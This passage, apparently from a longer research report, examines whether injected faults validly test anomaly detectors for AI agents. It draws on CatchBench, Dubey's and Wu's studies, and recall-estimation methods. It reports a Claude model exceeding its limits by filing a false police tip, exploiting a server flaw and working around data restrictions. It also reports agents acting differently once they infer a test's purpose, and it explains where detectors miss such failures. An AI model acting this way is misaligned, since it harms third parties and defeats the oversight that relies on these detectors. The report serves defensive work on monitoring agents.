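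The builder has to keep runs that share material together when dividing the data into training and test sets. This applies to a faulty run and its clean pair, runs of the same task, and runs in the same invented world. The 660 τ-bench runs in CatchBench are four attempts at each of 165 tasks, by four different models. Zhao and colleagues followed the existing practice of splitting these by run, so a detector may have trained on other attempts at a test task. They caution that the results don't show how it would do on new tasks. For the OpenHands runs, they kept all attempts at the same programming problem together.

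Pairing can also remove a shortcut. To test whether detectors can tell outdated links from deleted ones, Zhao and colleagues planted each fault in a separate copy of the same 166 runs. Because both classes share the same tasks and original runs, a detector can't use those to tell the faults apart.

Next, the builder can hold out whole fault types and whole generators. For example, a detector might train on wrong payments written by one language model and be tested on skipped approvals written by another. Changing both at once makes a poor result hard to interpret, so it's better to change the generator first and keep the fault the same. A large drop in performance then suggests that the detector learned patterns specific to the first generator. TrajAD's good result on tasks left out of its training doesn't rule this out, because the edits and the procedure for completing the runs stayed the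 same. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn of a related problem when a generator shares biases with the system under test, and recommend varying the models, their training data, the tools and the sampling temperature.

Finally, the builder should repeat the test with several random seeds, because one lucky seed can make a detector look better than it is. CatchBench's main results include only one training run of GAAN, which had the highest score of any detector on the SWE-Gym runs, 0.85. Zhao and colleagues also trained GAAN and three similar detectors 20 times each, and the table shows the results.

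| Detector on SWE-Gym | Average AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GAAN | 0.774 | 0.091 |
| DOMINANT | 0.631 | 0.164 |
| CONAD | 0.596 | 0.099 |
| AnomalyDAE | 0.488 | 0.149 |
| G-Safeguard, trained on labels (5 seeds) | 0.824 | 0.007 |

Five seeds weren't enough for the unstable detectors. Going from five to 20 changed DOMINANT's average by more than 0.10.

The injector also places faults partly at random, and repeating only the training leaves their locations fixed. The distance measure found 70% of the outdated links with one set of locations, but an average of 65% across five sets. A builder should therefore vary the training seed and the injection seed separately, and publish the spread of results for each.

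## Do results on injected failures hold for real ones?

A dataset without shortcuts can still give misleading results if its injected failures differ from those agents produce on their own. The most direct check is to test the same detector on both kinds.

### One set of detectors, both kinds of failure

Dubey studied 2,823 runs, and most of the tests used injected faults such as loops, chains of tool errors, changes of goal and corrupted content. On the injected faults, the detector that accumulates its prediction errors had an average AUROC of 0.80.

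Dubey then collected 30 runs at a temperature of 0.9 with no injected faults, and 11 of them failed. The detectors' AUROC was 0.31 to 0.42, so they tended to rank normal runs as more suspicious than failed ones. They caught one of three runs in which the agent made up a figure. After Dubey recalibrated the detectors on normal runs at the same temperature, they still flagged 36% of normal runs.

Seven of the 11 failures were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call found all seven, with no false alarms. The aborts may explain why the AUROC was below 0.5. A run that stops early contains few unusual steps, and a detector that adds up surprises has fewer steps in which to reach a high total.

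The sample of 11 failed and 19 normal runs is very small. Random scores would give an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of tests of this size, so the detectors may have done no worse than chance. Catching one made-up figure out of three is compatible with a true recall from 1% to 91%. The temperature also changed along with the kind of failure. Injecting the usual faults into runs at temperature 0.9 would show how much of the drop was due to temperature alone.

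A larger comparison, which also appears to use only runs without injected faults, is less discouraging. At a temperature of 0.2, Dubey's detector caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of 63 normal runs. At 0.9, it caught 40% and flagged 6 of 38. The odds that a run had failed were about three times as high after an alarm, compared with about 100 times for SKYNET on its own test set. Programs that recalculated totals and checked for missing tool calls caught 96% of the failures at both temperatures with no false alarms. However, Dubey had written them after inspecting failures from the first group.

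Some natural failures are too rare to study this way. Dubey planned to test detection of made-up figures separately and decided in advance that this would need at least ten cases. The 55 runs produced two, so Dubey drew no conclusion. Deliberately provoking the agents produced 26 cases but left only two normal runs, and the detector needs 15 to learn normal behaviour.

### Other models and outside datasets

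Dubey's detector also had trouble when only the language model changed. As noted earlier, its AUROC fell to 0.527 when it was moved from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, then recovered to 0.885 after recalibration. The tasks, tools and plan for injecting faults stayed the same, so the cause was a different pattern of normal behaviour. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 3-billion-parameter one also reduced the detector to chance, but recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may have been harder to detect.

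Dubey also tried the detector on two collections from other researchers. On AFTraj-2K, the AUROC was 0.745, but recall was 4.8% with false alarms limited to 5%. On 604 runs from ATBench, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the detector caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs. A company that knew only the AUROC values would have expected similar recall on both.

ATBench's runs are synthetic, but Dubey did not help design their failures. The detector caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, and 47% of those in which it failed to check a tool's output. It caught only 4% of the runs in which the agent gave inaccurate information. The detector evidently responds to unusual actions much more than to false statements, so its recall on real failures would depend heavily on how many involve false statements.

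Simulated results can also depend on assumptions about other parts of a system. Dubey simulated a lightweight detector that runs all the time and calls a language-model judge only when necessary. With a hypothetical judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of normal cases, this arrangement found 82% as many failures as judging every step. Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases. Using these rates in the simulation lowered the 82% figure to 43%.

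### Why injected failures can be easier to detect

Injected faults tend to be abrupt. The interceptor changes one tool result or message, and the run departs from normal at that step. Natural failures can develop gradually. Over a long session, an invoice agent might first require written approval, then accept "looks fine", and finally treat the lack of an objection as consent. Each change is small. Dubey's detector caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of five datasets, but no detector caught slow drift by scoring how surprising each step was.

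Natural failures are also often plausible. Unlike a timeout, which produces an error message, a made-up figure can look exactly like a correct one. Injection can produce plausible failures too, and detectors do badly on them. For example, when Dubey's injector gave agents the wrong document, the main detector caught at most 20% of cases in any dataset.

A detector's overall recall depends heavily on the mix of failures. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tool errors, 80% of loops and 10% of plausible wrong values. In a test with equal numbers of each, its overall recall is about 62%. If plausible wrong values make up 80% of a company's real failures and the other two types make up 10% each, its overall recall is about 26%.

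A company that knows its own mix of failures can correct for this by weighting the recall for each type, but only if the test includes every type and the detector does equally well on injected and natural examples of the same type. Dubey didn't inject silent aborts, so no weighting could have predicted the results on the 30 natural runs. Natural loops may also differ from injected ones. An injector may repeat an identical call, while a stuck agent may reword its query each time, and a rule that counts identical calls would miss the agent's loop.

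The agent may also behave differently in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

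Anomalies may therefore be more common in staged situations than in comparable real ones. Models also sometimes write down what they think a test is for. A detector that reads the agent's reasoning could learn to associate those remarks with anomalies, which would be another shortcut.

Comparisons between agents may carry over to real use better than absolute rates do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Comparisons between detectors may not carry over, since the ranking of prompt-injection detectors changed almost completely from one attack benchmark to another.

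### Eight weeks of unnoticed failures

Injected failures don't show how long real ones go unnoticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined this in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but over eight weeks Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator reported normal operation.

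| Incident | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The agent saved notes in a file with a special function, and the system then blanked its replies | 13 hours |
| A component couldn't find a file and stopped filtering its results | 5 days |
| A monitoring script crashed on a malformed character | 7 days |
| Backups to an external disk failed because the operating system refused access | 60 days |

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a daily summary looked shallow.

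In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web broke a request to a language model. A logging mistake put the resulting error messages into the data for a nightly summary. The model that wrote the summary turned these messages into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a normal report. A fault injector could easily plant the malformed character, but in a test copy of the system without the logging mistake, the request would just fail and the tester would record a harmless fault.

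Wu divides most incidents into a trigger, a flaw that spreads the problem, and a gap that hides it. Injectors usually supply only the trigger, so the test system must contain the same flaws and gaps as the real one.

Other incidents left nothing for a trace-reading detector to judge. One job never started because nobody had scheduled it, so it produced no trace. During the backup failure, the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty output was recorded as normal.

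These figures come from one system. Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent annotators, and the collection leaves out failures that the tests caught at once and those nobody has found yet. The existing checks were mostly software tests and audits, so the 70% isn't a miss rate for anomaly detectors that read traces.

### A false tip to the police

Natural failures can also arise when every tool works. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a flaw in a server, submitted forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

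While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company notified the police on 7 October.

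A rule that looks for error messages would probably have missed this run, because the model submitted the form successfully. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so a detector that checked the actions only against those instructions might have missed it too. A tester would have had to think of such a case beforehand to include it in an injected dataset.

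Search Engine Journal reports that many of Anthropic's cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Testers can create similar conditions by giving an agent a task it can't complete and recording what it does, instead of scripting a bad action. They still choose the circumstances, but any failure comes from the agent.

Anthropic has since introduced measures to detect and prevent such behaviour, and they blocked every reported case when the company tested them. This is good evidence that they would stop the same failures from recurring, but weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because the company already knew these cases when it ran the test. A test on known failures also doesn't show how often the measures would block legitimate work.

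A convincing explanation in the trace can make a natural failure harder to recognise. In an earlier group of incidents, Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the connection was real. A detector that relied on the agent's stated reasons could have classified an attack on a real company as an authorised exercise.

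### Earlier debates about artificial test data

Researchers in network security have argued about artificial data for decades. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic with planted attacks, in a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the laboratory had not shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect false alarms. Mahoney and Chan (2003) later found that certain packet-header values occurred only in attacks, so a detector could do well by recognising these artefacts of the simulation.

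Sommer and Paxson (*Outside the Closed World*, 2010) asked why anomaly detectors that did well in the laboratory were so rarely used in real networks. Their reasons included the variety of normal traffic, the serious consequences of errors and the difference between unusual and harmful activity. Agents raise the same difficulties. When Snowflake reviewed flagged agent sessions, for instance, most turned out to be authorised work. Sommer and Paxson recommended testing on real traffic and examining what a detector actually responds to.

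Evidence from software testing is more encouraging. Developers often judge a set of tests by planting small artificial bugs, called mutants, and counting how many the tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five programs. Test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code the tests ran. But about 27% of the real bugs had no counterpart among the commonly used mutants, and Papadakis and colleagues (2018) later found that the relationship was weak among test sets of the same size.

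The relationship may well be weaker for agents. Mutants are small changes to a program's code, as are many real bugs. Fault injectors for agents mostly change the agent's surroundings, whereas many natural failures come from the agent's own decisions. Just and colleagues also studied whether mutants can be used to identify the better set of tests, which is easier than estimating what share of real bugs a set will catch.

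### Where injection is a sound test

Injection works well for regression tests, which check that a known problem hasn't returned. After an incident, a company can plant the same fault and see whether the detector catches it. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while the checks added afterwards would block 13 from happening again. In 12 cases, the original checks missed a kind of problem nobody had considered.

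Planting a fault also shows whether a detector works at all. For months, 67 of the checks in Wu's system had run an empty command and reported success. This was discovered when Wu deliberately introduced a violation and no alarm followed.

Injection also suits known operational faults, such as timeouts, refused permissions and unreachable services. An injected timeout can give the agent exactly the same error as a real one, and the agent's response is genuine. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends fault injection as a starting point for testing agents under such conditions, but notes that few agent frameworks support it.

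Another sound use of injected failures is to plot a sensitivity curve, which shows how recall changes with the strength of a fault. For the invoice agent, a tester could copy the same set of runs four times and raise the payments by 1%, 10%, 100% and 900% respectively. The detector might catch few overpayments below 10% and nearly all above 100%. The curve is useful even if the tester doesn't know how often overpayments of each size occur. The same method works for delays, the number of repeated calls or how quickly an agent departs from its task.

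Injected failures alone can't be used to estimate a detector's recall in real use. That would require a complete list of failure types, the frequency of each, and evidence that detectors catch real failures as well as they catch injected ones. Huo and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is sufficient, so a tester can't tell from the test what share of real failures the injected types cover. Injected failures also can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

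### Combining injection, natural failures and random review

A better design uses each kind of evidence for what it measures well. To measure its models' behaviour, OpenAI similarly combines fixed tests, observation of real use and a search for failures by AI agents.

The tester can start by injecting every known type of fault at several strengths, using the deployed agent's model, prompt and tools. The tester should repeat these injections and the calibration whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

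The tester needs natural failures that someone found without the detector's help, for example through customer complaints or corrections in the accounts. Failures that the detector found can't measure its recall, because it caught all of them by definition. Suppose the detector flags 18 of 30 independently discovered failures. Its recall on them is 60%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 77%. If the injected tests had predicted 85% for the same mix of failure types, they were probably too easy.

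Even these failures are a biased sample, since people complain mostly about problems they can see. To estimate how many anomalies everyone has missed, reviewers have to read a random sample of the runs that the detector did not flag. Let T be the number of flagged runs that reviewers confirm as anomalous, U the number of unflagged runs, and k the number of anomalies in a random sample of n unflagged runs. Then

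recall ≈ T / (T + U × k/n)

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a company's 100,000 invoice runs, and reviewers confirm 400 of those flagged. The table shows the estimate for two sample sizes from the other 99,000 runs, taking the 400 as exact.

| Unflagged runs reviewed | Anomalies found | Estimated missed anomalies | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 198 | 67% | 36% to 94% |
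| 10,000 | 20 | 198 | 67% | 57% to 77% |

At ten minutes per run, the smaller sample takes 167 hours and still leaves a very wide interval. The larger one takes about 1,670 hours.

Reviewers can save some work by reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results accordingly, but they can't ignore the runs with low scores. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged runs are close to the threshold and 95,000 are far below it, and reviewers read 500 from each group. If they find 15 anomalies in the first group, that suggests it contains about 120. If they find none in the second, it could still contain up to about 570. If the detector has a blind spot like the one for silent aborts, most of the missed anomalies may be in the second group.

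The reviewers should see flagged and unflagged runs mixed together, without the detector's scores. A tester can add some runs with injected faults to measure how often reviewers miss them. If they find only 80% of the injected faults, the two anomalies found in the sample of 1,000 become an estimated 2.5, and the detector's estimated recall falls from 67% to 62%. Natural anomalies may be harder to spot than injected ones, which would make the true recall even lower. Reviewers also need outside records to find failures that leave no sign in the trace.

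Random review doesn't work for very rare failures. If a serious failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. A company can instead search its records for particular signs. Anthropic did this when it scanned 481 million transcripts for earlier incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Such a search finds only what its designers know to look for. Injection may therefore be the only practical way to get enough test cases for the rarest failures. Recall on those cases should be reported as recall on injected failures, not as recall in real use.
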